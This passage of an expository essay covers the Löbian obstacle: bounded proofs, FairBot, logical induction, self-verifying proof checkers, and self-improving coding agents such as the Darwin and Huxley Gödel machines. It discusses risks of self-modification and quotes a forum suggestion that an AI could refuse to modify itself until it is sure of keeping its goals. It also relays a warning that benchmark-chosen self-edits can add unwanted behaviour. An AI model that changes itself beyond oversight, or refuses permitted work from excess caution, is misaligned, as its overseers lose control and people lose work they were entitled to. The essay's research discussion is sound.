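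4. To get a proof for a particular *k*, we only have to write *k* into the general proof, which adds about $\log k$ characters. For large *k* the result is shorter than *g*(*k*), so $\psi(k)$ does have a short enough proof, and *p*(*k*) follows.

The assumption fails when *p*(*k*) is 0 = 1 and *f*(*k*) is *k*. *T* can prove the case for each *k* separately, since each is a bounded consistency statement. If *T* proved a single statement covering every *k*, the theorem would give a proof of 0 = 1.

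### Two programs that cooperate

Critch's main example is a game between two programs that can read each other's code. Each program either cooperates or defects. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does.

Moshe Tennenholtz had already studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, but adding a comment to the code of one makes both defect. Critch's program, FairBot, avoids this problem by searching for a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

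Two copies of FairBot can cooperate when they play against each other, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, which suggests that both searches will run out and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and without hints all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

For large *k*, both programs cooperate. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy. If *p*(*k*) has a proof within *k* characters, FairBot's code makes it find the proof and cooperate, so *p*(*k*) is true. *T* can prove this for all *k* at once, and the bounded theorem then gives *p*(*k*) for all large *k*. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided that each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and allows longer proofs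 when the opponent's code is longer. FairBot can't be exploited, because a sound theory has no proof that a defecting opponent will cooperate.

The theorem doesn't establish how large *k* must be. It also limits the length of proofs but not the time needed to find them, so a program that tried every string in turn could take far too long to be useful.

In this game the programs' self-trust is justified because finding the proof makes the proved statement true. But in the reservoir example, a proof that an action is safe has no effect on the water. Suppose the parent wants a single proof that covers successors with every length limit *k*. If it can show, for all *k*, that a proof of safety within *k* characters implies safety, then by Critch's theorem it can already prove safety for all large *k*, so it faces the Löbian obstacle again. A length limit helps only when the parent knows the limit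 in advance and has the resources for a proof that grows with it.

### Prices instead of proofs

FairBot either finds a proof within its limit or acts as if none exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, moves from this all-or-nothing rule to logical induction, which assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

People often assign probabilities to mathematical facts they haven't worked out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the $10^{100}$th digit of π. The digit isn't random, but most people would give each possible value a probability of about one tenth. A coherent assignment like the one in the 2013 theorem can't express this uncertainty. If the digit is 7 and the base theory proves it, the assignment must give that statement probability 1, however long the calculation takes.

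In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Prices can change every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. On day *n*, for example, the list could contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. We value its holdings in every "world", meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. Some of these worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses across these worlds never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. A market is a logical inductor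 if no trader exploits it.

A trader can profit even from sentences that the theory never settles. Suppose a share of $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ sells for 20 cents and a share of its negation for 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total and pay 10, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in every world. If the market offered these prices every day, a trader could repeat the purchase without limit, so a logical inductor has to bring the two prices to a total of 1 dollar.

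*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* raises the possibility of defining probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may be inconsistent. The worlds used to calculate a trader's gains and losses are already impossible worlds in this sense, so the inductor can be uncertain about a theorem until the prover proves it.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor for any such theorem prover, in three steps:

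1. *Limit the losses.* The algorithm lists all the efficient traders and makes many copies of each. Every copy has a budget of a whole number of dollars, and the algorithm scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than that in any world that is still possible.
2. *Combine the traders.* It adds the copies together into one large trader, with weights that halve for each later trader and each extra dollar of budget. The total possible loss is then finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, so could the large one.
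3. *Find prices that leave no profit.* Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing in any world: at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on. Its total gains stay below 1 dollar, so it can't exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist. Suppose we raise the price of every sentence the large trader buys and lower the price of every sentence it sells, keeping all prices between 0 and 1 dollar. If the trades depend continuously on the prices, the theorem guarantees that some set of prices does not change under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

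Trading strategies must be continuous because sentences can refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence can be equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must have a price in between at which it does neither. The strict inequalities in the 2013 theorem have a similar effect.

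The base theory can be very weak. Prices converge, and become coherent in the limit, even for a theory that can't describe computation. For the results about self-reference, the theory must represent computable functions, meaning that it can prove each function's correct value on any particular input. Robinson arithmetic (Q) does this. All the results below can therefore apply to an agent that doesn't use ZFC or even mathematical induction, so smoofra's preference for weak mathematics doesn't rule any of them out.

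### What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor's prices come from a program, so sentences about them are ordinary sentences of arithmetic. For each day *n*, let $\chi_n$ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day *n* is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\chi_n$ on day *n* approaches 80 cents as *n* grows. The 2013 assignment gives a similar answer for its sentence *W*, but the difference between that assignment and the symbol *P* can be infinitesimal. A logical inductor's price on any given day is a definite fraction, and anyone who runs the program can see whether it is below 80 cents. On later days the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

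A logical inductor also learns to describe its own probabilities with an error that shrinks towards zero, if an efficient program generates the sentences. It can't describe them exactly, for the same reason that no exact version of the 2013 schema is possible.

Prices do much better than proofs on questions of consistency. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of "this theory has no contradiction within *f*(*n*) symbols" approaches 1 dollar as *n* increases. The inductor doesn't need a proof of the statement, which would have to grow at least as fast as some power of *f*(*n*). The result also holds for stronger consistent theories, so if ZFC is consistent, an inductor that relies on PA comes to assign high probability to ZFC having no short contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that proofs would be too long in this case.

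A program could get this far by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone refutes it. But a logical inductor also learns to predict inconsistency. If an efficient program lists one inconsistent theory for each day, the price of "the *n*th theory is inconsistent" on day *n* approaches 1 dollar, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

Full consistency is different. The price of $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the theorem prover never rules out structures with extra numbers that code a "proof" of a contradiction. More generally, if PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence *S*, slides on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues give the limit

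$$C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(S)} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}_\infty(S) \;\le\; 1 - C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(S)},$$

where *C* is a positive constant and $\kappa(S)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints *S*. Nothing guarantees that the limit for $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ is high. A designer can condition the prices on $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$, and the result is a logical inductor for PA with that axiom added. But the consistency of the enlarged theory then has a price strictly between 0 and 1 as well.

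This partly supports smoofra's suggestion that an agent could believe in its own soundness with high probability. If the agent only has to rely on proofs up to some computable length, its confidence in PA's consistency up to that length will eventually exceed 99% and keep rising. An agent that needs 99% confidence in PA's full consistency may never reach it by logical induction.

### Trust in later beliefs

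The 2013 theorem doesn't cover a successor that has calculated more than its parent, and logical induction partly fills this gap. Ask a logical inductor how likely a sentence *S* is, supposing that on some later day it will give *S* a probability above *p*. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the answer will be at least about *p*:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(S \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(S) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

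This is a rough statement of the theorem. The exact version concerns an efficiently generated sequence of sentences, and the error disappears only as the days go on. It also replaces the sharp condition "above *p*" with one that takes effect gradually over a small interval, because the sharp version is false. For example, let *S* be equivalent to "my later price will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that the later price will be 50 cents or more, *S* must be false, so the inductor gives it a probability close to 0. If it supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives *S* a probability of about one half.

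The rule resembles van Fraassen's principle about tomorrow's probabilities, and it lets the inductor trust conclusions it can't yet predict. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, it also expects its later probability for a sentence to equal its present one on average. An agent that relied on these probabilities could keep running the same program for longer without giving up mathematical strength at each step.

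But the theorem is about the later prices of the same program with the same theorem prover. A successor with a different design would have to earn trust through its record. The paper compares this with G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced striking formulas, often without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one. Similarly, if an efficient program produces a sequence of sentences that are all theorems, a logical inductor comes to believe each new one, often long before the prover reaches it. That could apply to a successor's mathematical claims if every claim is provable, but the parent still wouldn't know what the successor will do with them.

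### The price of generality

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Each day it takes more traders into account, considers every relevant combination of true and false for the sentences they trade, and searches for suitable prices by brute force. It also can't concentrate on a chosen question. A reader of Yuan's post objected to this, since much of a mathematician's skill lies in judging what to work on. The same limitation would be a problem for an agent that has to decide today about one particular successor.

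The method does not have to use the full class of polynomial-time traders. With a narrower class, such as traders that need at most $n^2$ steps, the algorithm would run faster but detect fewer patterns. *Math for AI safety* still presents the 2016 framework as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

One of the drawbacks would remain even with a better algorithm, because no program can compute, for every sentence *S* and every margin, a day after which the price of *S* is within that margin of 1 dollar if *S* is a theorem. With such a program, we could decide whether any sentence *S* is a theorem by searching for a proof of *S* while checking its prices after the computed days against smaller and smaller margins. If *S* is a theorem, we would find the proof. If it isn't, its price approaches a limit below 1 dollar, so we would eventually find a price outside the margin. But no program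 can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that represents computable functions.

An agent with such prices would know that they eventually become trustworthy, but it would have no general way to tell whether they already are when it must approve a successor.

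## Proof checkers that verify themselves

Proof assistants accept only complete proofs, so their users don't have to wonder whether an estimate has converged, as a logical inductor's users would. But users of proof assistants do have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Engineers have tried to verify such programs, often using the programs themselves, and have had to work around Gödel's theorem to do it.

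### What a kernel does

Most of the code in a proof assistant only helps people find proofs. In many proof assistants, only a small part, the kernel, can create an object of type "theorem", and it does so by applying one rule of logic at a time. A bug elsewhere can make a proof harder to find, but it can't produce a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), has about 400 lines of code.

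Short kernels can still have bugs, and Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives examples from earlier versions of HOL. Many involve renaming variables. HOL tells variables apart by name and type, so a formula can contain two variables named *x*, one that stands for a truth value and one of an unspecified type. A function that takes the first and returns the second ignores its input. If a user later sets the unspecified type to "truth value", the kernel has to rename one of the variables, because otherwise the two become the same and the function returns its input. Some versions failed to do this. Harrison also mentions an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but people later traced the supposed solution to a bug in the prover.

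A logic can prove that its own kernel applies the rules correctly, because this is a claim about what a short program does. But it can't prove that its rules and axioms never lead to a contradiction, unless they are inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything.

### HOL Light with an axiom added or removed

HOL has a type of truth values, a type of individuals, and a type of functions from any type to any other. Its axioms include one for the existence of infinitely many individuals. The natural way to prove HOL consistent is to find a set to represent each type. The functions from individuals to truth values need a larger set than the individuals, the functions from those functions to truth values need a larger one still, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any collection is big enough to hold all these sets.

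Harrison used HOL Light to prove two results that come close to self-verification. In the first, he added an axiom that a large enough collection exists, and used it to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent. ZFC already proves that such collections exist, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom. In the second, he removed the axiom of infinity from the logic under study. That logic has a model with a single individual, in which every type is finite, and ordinary HOL has a collection large enough to contain all of these types. Ordinary HOL therefore proves, with no added axiom, that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

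The result without infinity is more useful to an engineer. Almost all the bugs found in HOL kernels had involved renaming, and such a bug leads to a contradiction whether or not there are infinitely many individuals. Harrison could therefore rule out most of the errors he worried about without assuming anything new.

A bug in HOL Light might have let a faulty proof through. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed anywhere else would show up in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, a proof assistant with different code. But his verification left out the rules for introducing definitions. It also treated the kernel's code as a set of mathematical functions, so it missed a known weakness of the programming language that lets other code alter the text strings inside a theorem.

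Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, covered definitions as well. They produced a new version of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical description, and proved that every theorem this version creates follows from HOL's rules. They wrote the assumption about sets into the theorems that need it instead of adding an axiom, so a reader can see what each result depends on.

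| Claim about HOL | Can HOL prove it? |
|---|---|
| The kernel's code applies the rules correctly | Yes |
| The rules lead only from true sentences to true sentences, in any interpretation of the types as sets | Yes |
| HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent | Yes |
| If there is a suitable universe of sets with an infinite member, HOL is consistent | Yes |
| HOL is consistent | Only if it is inconsistent |

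Rules that preserve truth don't guarantee consistency, because the axioms might have no interpretation that makes them all true. Kumar and colleagues stress this distinction in reply to people who think Gödel's theorem makes self-verification pointless.

In a Cambridge dissertation, Kumar (2016) designed the kernel to run on a CakeML system with a verified compiler. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach later built on the HOL formalisation, nicknamed Candle, in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*. They proved the consistency of a richer version of HOL, in which one symbol can have different definitions at different types.

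Kumar and colleagues hoped that the verified kernel might one day check the proof of its own correctness, which they thought would be closer to true self-verification than any theorem prover had come. They conceded that this still wouldn't be conclusive, since a broken checker might accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. People who distrust the proof assistant that checked the existing proof can export the proof and check it with another assistant.

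### Coq and Lean

In Coq and Lean, a proof is an expression, and the kernel accepts it as a proof of a sentence if it has the right type. To compare two types, the kernel may have to carry out calculations inside them. If some of these calculations never ended, the kernel might never finish checking the proof. *Normalisation* is the property that all these calculations end.

The MetaCoq project has formalised Coq's theory in Coq and built a verified kernel, taking normalisation as an assumption. It has to assume something of this kind because normalisation implies Coq's consistency, which Coq can't prove if it is consistent. Normalisation implies consistency because it would let any proof of a contradiction be calculated through to a final form, and Coq's rules allow no proof of a contradiction in that form. The assumption serves the same purpose as Harrison's axiom, though it is about calculations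 instead of sets.

Lean's history shows why people want more assurance than a short kernel and a good reputation provide. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a bug in Lean 3's kernel that would let it accept a false theorem. Lean 4 extended the kernel, partly to make it faster, and introduced several such bugs. Lean's independent checkers also stopped working after the rewrite. Some of the new features changed the theory, so the consistency proof in Carneiro's thesis doesn't directly cover Lean 4.

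Carneiro wrote a new checker in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. He can also use Lean to prove that the checker is correct. While formalising the theory, he found an error in his own thesis, in the proof that any two types of the same expression are equal. The consistency argument still holds because it can be made another way. But a proof that the checker works needs this fact in some form, and in 2024 he had to list that fact as a conjecture.

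By the published version of *Lean4Lean* (2026), Carneiro had proved parts of the kernel correct, and the work had led to another bug being found and fixed. The proof that Lean's theorems are true in its intended interpretation was still informal in January 2026, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). A complete formal proof in Lean would need an assumption beyond Lean's own very strong logic.

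Lean's users also rely on comparing checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena runs independently written checkers on the same tests, including faulty proofs that a checker should reject. This protects well against coding errors, because several programmers are unlikely to make the same one. It would not reveal a contradiction in Lean's logic, because every correct checker would accept a proof of that contradiction.

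### A checker that approves its replacement

Milawa, a proof checker with a much weaker logic than HOL's, already does something like approving a successor. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) explains that a user can replace the entire checker with a new version, but must supply a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one will accept. The new version may work faster by taking larger steps, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

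Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because Milawa never has to prove that its theorems are true. It only compares one checker with another, as in Wei Dai's proposal for successors. The original checker still needs a separate proof of reliability. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis used HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, to prove that Milawa, down to its machine code, prints only true theorems. HOL is strong enough to prove this without any added assumption.

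Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a system that could accept a new version of itself because the new version's conclusions are true, even if the old version couldn't have reached them. According to *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, where Fallenstein worked, the aim was partly to find out where the engineering difficulties lie, since theory alone might be misleading.

Fallenstein and Kumar began with the reflection schema. Inside HOL4 they used a coded copy of HOL, which they call inner HOL. Kumar and colleagues had already proved that any sentence provable in inner HOL is true in every interpretation of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that an inaccessible cardinal exists and used it to build one such interpretation. They then wrote about 1,800 lines of code that take a sentence and prove that it means the same in this interpretation as in ordinary HOL. Together these steps prove "if inner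 HOL proves *S*, then *S*". The method works even when *S* is false. In that case, by Löb's theorem, HOL cannot prove the conditional without the added assumption if HOL is consistent.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If updates can't change the replacement mechanism, the engineers can verify the proof checker and establish the reflection principle once. If updates can change the mechanism, each version has to trust proofs about versions that will themselves trust proofs. The principle above can't be used repeatedly in this way, because inner HOL can't assume the inaccessible cardinal that justifies trusting it.

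To solve this, Fallenstein and Kumar count both cardinals and updates. Let $L(t)$ be the claim that there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$ be the claim that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The system installs *v* only if it has a proof that, for every *t*, $L(t)$ implies $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$. The reflection principle is then:

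$$\text{if inner HOL proves } \forall t\,\big(L(t) \to \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\big), \text{ then } \forall t\,\big(L(t+1) \to \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\big).$$

Trusting the proof requires assuming one more cardinal. But installing *v* also uses one update, so if *v* is safe for *t* updates, the system that installs it is safe for *t* + 1. The engineers can therefore prove that $L(t+1)$ implies that the current system is safe for *t* + 1 updates. This proof has the same form as the one the system requires for *v*, so every version can require the same of the next.

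The method, which they call *model polymorphism*, resembles Fallenstein's proposal with the constant κ, but the proof covers every *t*, so nobody has to choose the number of updates in advance. The system also never has to prove that the cardinals exist, because each version proves only that it is safe if they do. The people who install the first version must accept $L(t)$ for every *t* to conclude that the file will always be safe. This assumption is slightly stronger than Lean's logic. Fallenstein and Kumar show that it would follow from a stronger axiom that set theorists commonly study, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal.

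### The reviews of 2016

When Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, it investigated MIRI's research mainly through detailed reviews of technical papers. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) quotes the reviews and gives MIRI's responses.

The external reviewer of the HOL paper pointed out that the paper was motivated by self-updating programs but didn't apply its method to one. The approach might fail at scale in hard-to-predict ways. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar didn't seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which the operating system in their example would need.

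Soares agreed. Kumar was leading a follow-on project to implement reflection in HOL, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. Soares added that MIRI hoped to learn which problems arise in an implementation, and to encourage people who work on verification to build tools for systems that change themselves. He said MIRI did not intend to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers.

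One of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the logical obstacle would matter for practical AI, and thought it was probably no problem for reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use. This is close to smoofra's 2013 reply, and Soares accepted most of it. He saw the task as turning that intuition into a theory, and pointed to the forthcoming work on logical induction.

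Another adviser suggested that an agent could just add reflection axioms for as many generations of successors as it needs. Soares replied that this helps "in a sense", and that MIRI wasn't refusing to pick a large number of generations. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a deeper gap in the theory of reasoning, which he wanted to understand.

The adviser's suggestion is close to what the engineers do. Harrison needed one axiom, and MetaCoq needs one assumption about calculations. Such an assumption is enough because people, not the checker, decide whether to accept it. If somebody writes a checker with a stronger logic, its users can look at its record, compare it with other checkers and decide whether to accept a further assumption. The operating system in Fallenstein and Kumar's example has to approve its updates without such people, so its designers must settle in advance what every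 later version may assume. They therefore need inaccessible cardinals for every *t*, although one such cardinal was enough to trust a single proof.

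## AI systems that improve themselves without proofs

Programs that rewrite their own code now exist, and most of them prove nothing about the changes they make. Many are coding agents, which combine a language model (a program trained to continue text) with tools for running commands and editing files. The results about provability concern a different kind of agent, such as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, which reasons in a fixed theory, acts only when it has a proof, and must accept its successor's conclusions before it knows what they are.

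### Do language-model agents meet the premises?

A language model has no axioms. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software around it picks one, appends it and repeats the process. We could collect all the arithmetical sentences that a model would label true and treat them as its theory. But no rules of inference connect these sentences, and the model may label a sentence true in one wording and false in another. If the collection is contradictory, Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it, because the theorem is about consistent theories, but the contradictions also make the model harder to rely on.

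The agent, too, acts on the model's text without waiting for a proof. Lean can check a proof that a model writes in Lean, but it doesn't check the agent's other decisions, such as a change to the agent's own code.

Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove, so it doesn't stop such an agent from asserting, without proof, that its own conclusions are mostly right. How much to trust the assertion depends on the agent's record. Limits on computation still apply, because a language model is a program and no program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities over Robinson arithmetic.

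Even without proofs, somebody has to trust a successor in advance. An agent that writes its own replacement can't foresee everything the replacement will do, and the replacement may write another. Whoever trusts the replacement relies on reasoning that nobody has inspected, and needs grounds other than proof for doing so.

### Rewriting after a proof

The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), is much closer to the agent in the theorems. It has an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its surroundings and the utility it should maximise.

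The searcher tries small programs that build proofs one line at a time. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory as a theorem, which lets the machine reason from what it observes. To divide its time, the searcher gives each program *w* a starting probability $P(w)$ and works in phases. In phase *i* it runs each program whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, so a program's time limit doubles with each phase.

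Before it rewrites anything, the machine must prove that switching to the new code at a stated time gives higher expected utility than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code means continuing to search, so that option includes any better rewrite the search would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative. But the axioms must also be true for this conclusion to hold. For example, an axiom that overstates how fast a reservoir drains can be consistent with all the others, yet the machine might use it to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

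The proof also has to cover what the new code does later, including any changes it makes to itself. Schmidhuber counts this as an advantage, because one proof covers every level of self-modification. But the Löbian obstacle can arise here if the new code will act on proofs from the same axioms.

Some rewrites would have easy proofs. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the brief time it takes, whatever the exact utilities are. But the machine has to ignore any rewrite it can't prove is an improvement. A participant in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* thought people were less restricted. Mathematicians accept ZFC because it works, the participant argued, and a self-improving AI should likewise be able to accept axioms stronger than its built-in ones based on evidence.

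### Rewriting after a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. A tool for running tests, for instance, may help an agent with one language model and confuse an agent with another. Their program works as follows:

1. It starts an archive with a single agent, which has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
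2. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code to create a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

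The archive therefore keeps agents that score badly, as long as they work. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, a poor change made later improvements harder. When they had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed.

The experiments used two collections of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified tasks require changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot tasks cover several programming languages. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. The changes to the agent were ordinary engineering. One let it replace a piece of text instead of a whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best result. The changes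 also helped with a model that was not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing the scores that guide the Darwin machine and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), with the later success of each agent's descendants. They found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. Their own machine rates an agent by the share of tests that the agent and all its descendants pass combined, which gave correlations of 0.63 and 0.78. On a sample of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it solved 34 (56.67%), while the older methods solved 32 (53.33%) and 30 (50%), a small difference. The reported 2.38-fold reduction in processor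 time is more substantial.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt. This system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or another agent's attempt at the same task. The table gives the system's results, along with those reported for SICA in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

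| System | Tasks | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Random part of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin | Part of SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | All of Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley, run by Liu and colleagues | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley, run by Liu and colleagues | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% |
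| Mendel | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Only the Huxley and Mendel rows allow a direct comparison, because those runs used the same language model and the same starting agent.

The Darwin and Mendel agents do only part of the work of building their successors. They rewrite the software around a language model but don't retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues left retraining for later because it takes so much computing. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the Darwin machine can't alter them. Some newer systems have fewer restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system called Live-SWE-Agent that changes its tools while it is running.

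### What test scores leave open

A test measures an agent's performance only on the tasks it includes. Liu and colleagues tested the agent that the Huxley method had evolved on Polyglot on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. Despite its large gain on Polyglot, it solved 13.3% of the new tasks, fewer than the 16.7% that the original agent had solved. The Mendel agent improved on the new tasks, to 26.7%, but Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee a correct edit and that a faulty one can persist in later generations.

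Picking the highest-scoring of many agents also tends to overstate how good it is. The best Darwin agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, but only 30.7% of the full collection. The original agent had done about equally well on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so part of the gain on the 50 tasks was probably luck or a fit to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues also think language models' training data probably included SWE-bench, which makes scores on it harder to interpret.

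Rare failures are a more serious problem for testing. One defence of proofs in 2013 was that an AI might change itself a billion times, and should have no significant chance of a critical failure along the way. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the system, about a thousand of those billion changes would be ruinous. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per change must be below about one in $10^{11}$. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, we would need about $3 \times 10^{11}$ trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the situations the system will later face.

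The risk doesn't build up this way when every change comes with a correct proof from the same axioms. If the axioms are true, no change causes the failure that the proofs rule out. The axioms might be false, but all the changes share this single risk, so it doesn't grow with their number.

Relying on tests also requires being able to try again. Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew exactly how well each agent's descendants would do could make the Gödel machine's decisions without searching for proofs. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent matters and that developers can repeat every test under the same conditions. This is reasonable for coding tasks, which developers can reset after a failure, but the agent that controls the reservoir can't undo a flood. Schmidhuber had this harder situation in mind, since his machine runs only once, with no resets.

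Proof still can't practically replace the tests in these experiments, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new editing tool will help a language model solve more tasks.

### The argument over relevance

In the 2013 thread, Richard Loosemore, who had published on AI and complex systems, argued that most AIs capable of human-level intelligence would probably not depend on proof systems. He concluded that MIRI's argument therefore had almost no importance. The coding agents described above fit his expectation about how AI would work.

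Christiano agreed that the theorem was relevant only to systems that rely on formal logic, but thought nobody understood advanced AI well enough to dismiss it so confidently. He knew of no other way to describe general reasoning formally. He thought the alternatives were a mathematical advance that few mathematicians expected, or systems whose reasoning people understand only empirically, as with human brains. Language models are systems of this kind.

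He also denied that the strength of a proof system was the main issue. He wanted a formalism in which a system can think "Everything I think is pretty likely to be true" while the ordinary facts of logic still hold. The fact that a language model can easily produce this sentence doesn't explain when the sentence is justified, or what an agent may do because of it. Logical induction gives part of an explanation, though only for a reasoner with unlimited time to improve.

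Smoofra's second objection was that the real danger is wrong goals, not invalid deductions. Christiano answered that people may build a system before they understand it, and that better formal understanding reduces the risk of getting something they didn't want.

Another participant suggested leaving the problem to the AI, which could refuse to modify itself until it had worked out how to keep its goals. Someone replied that, given current understanding, an AI this cautious would do nothing productive, so its designers would build something else, quite possibly something they understood less well.

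Experience with coding agents supports smoofra's point about goals. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes chosen only for their benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour, and that repeated self-improvement could amplify them. Proofs about the same incomplete goal wouldn't help, because a Gödel machine would optimize a badly chosen utility function just as it would a good one. But MIRI also wanted proofs to keep a goal unchanged through many rewrites, and a well-chosen goal needs that protection too.

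In a related discussion, a graduate student in machine learning doubted that an AI would need to prove its changes safe or be able to. Learning already changes a system all the time, so the student saw little reason to treat self-modification as a separate problem. Another participant pointed out that the risk need not be the same for each change. If it falls from 1% to 0.1%, then to 0.01% and so on, the total risk stays below 2%, no matter how many changes the system makes.

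The student suggested a tool from probability theory for keeping the total risk low. Let $X_t$ measure the condition of the system at time *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. Suppose that the system acts only in ways that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{t+1} \mid \text{what the system knows at time } t] \ge X_t.$$

The expected value of *X* then never falls below its present value. Since *X* is at most 1, the probability that it is still above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value at that time. If *X* starts at 0.99, the system therefore has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

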